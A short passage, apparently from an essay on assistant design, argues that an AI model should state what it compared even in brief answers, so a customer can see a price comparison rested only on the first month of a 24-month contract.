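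A better safeguard is for the assistant to say what it compared, even in its shortest answers. "B, based on the first month's price" is only a few words longer than "B", and it gives the customer a reason to ask about the other 23 months.
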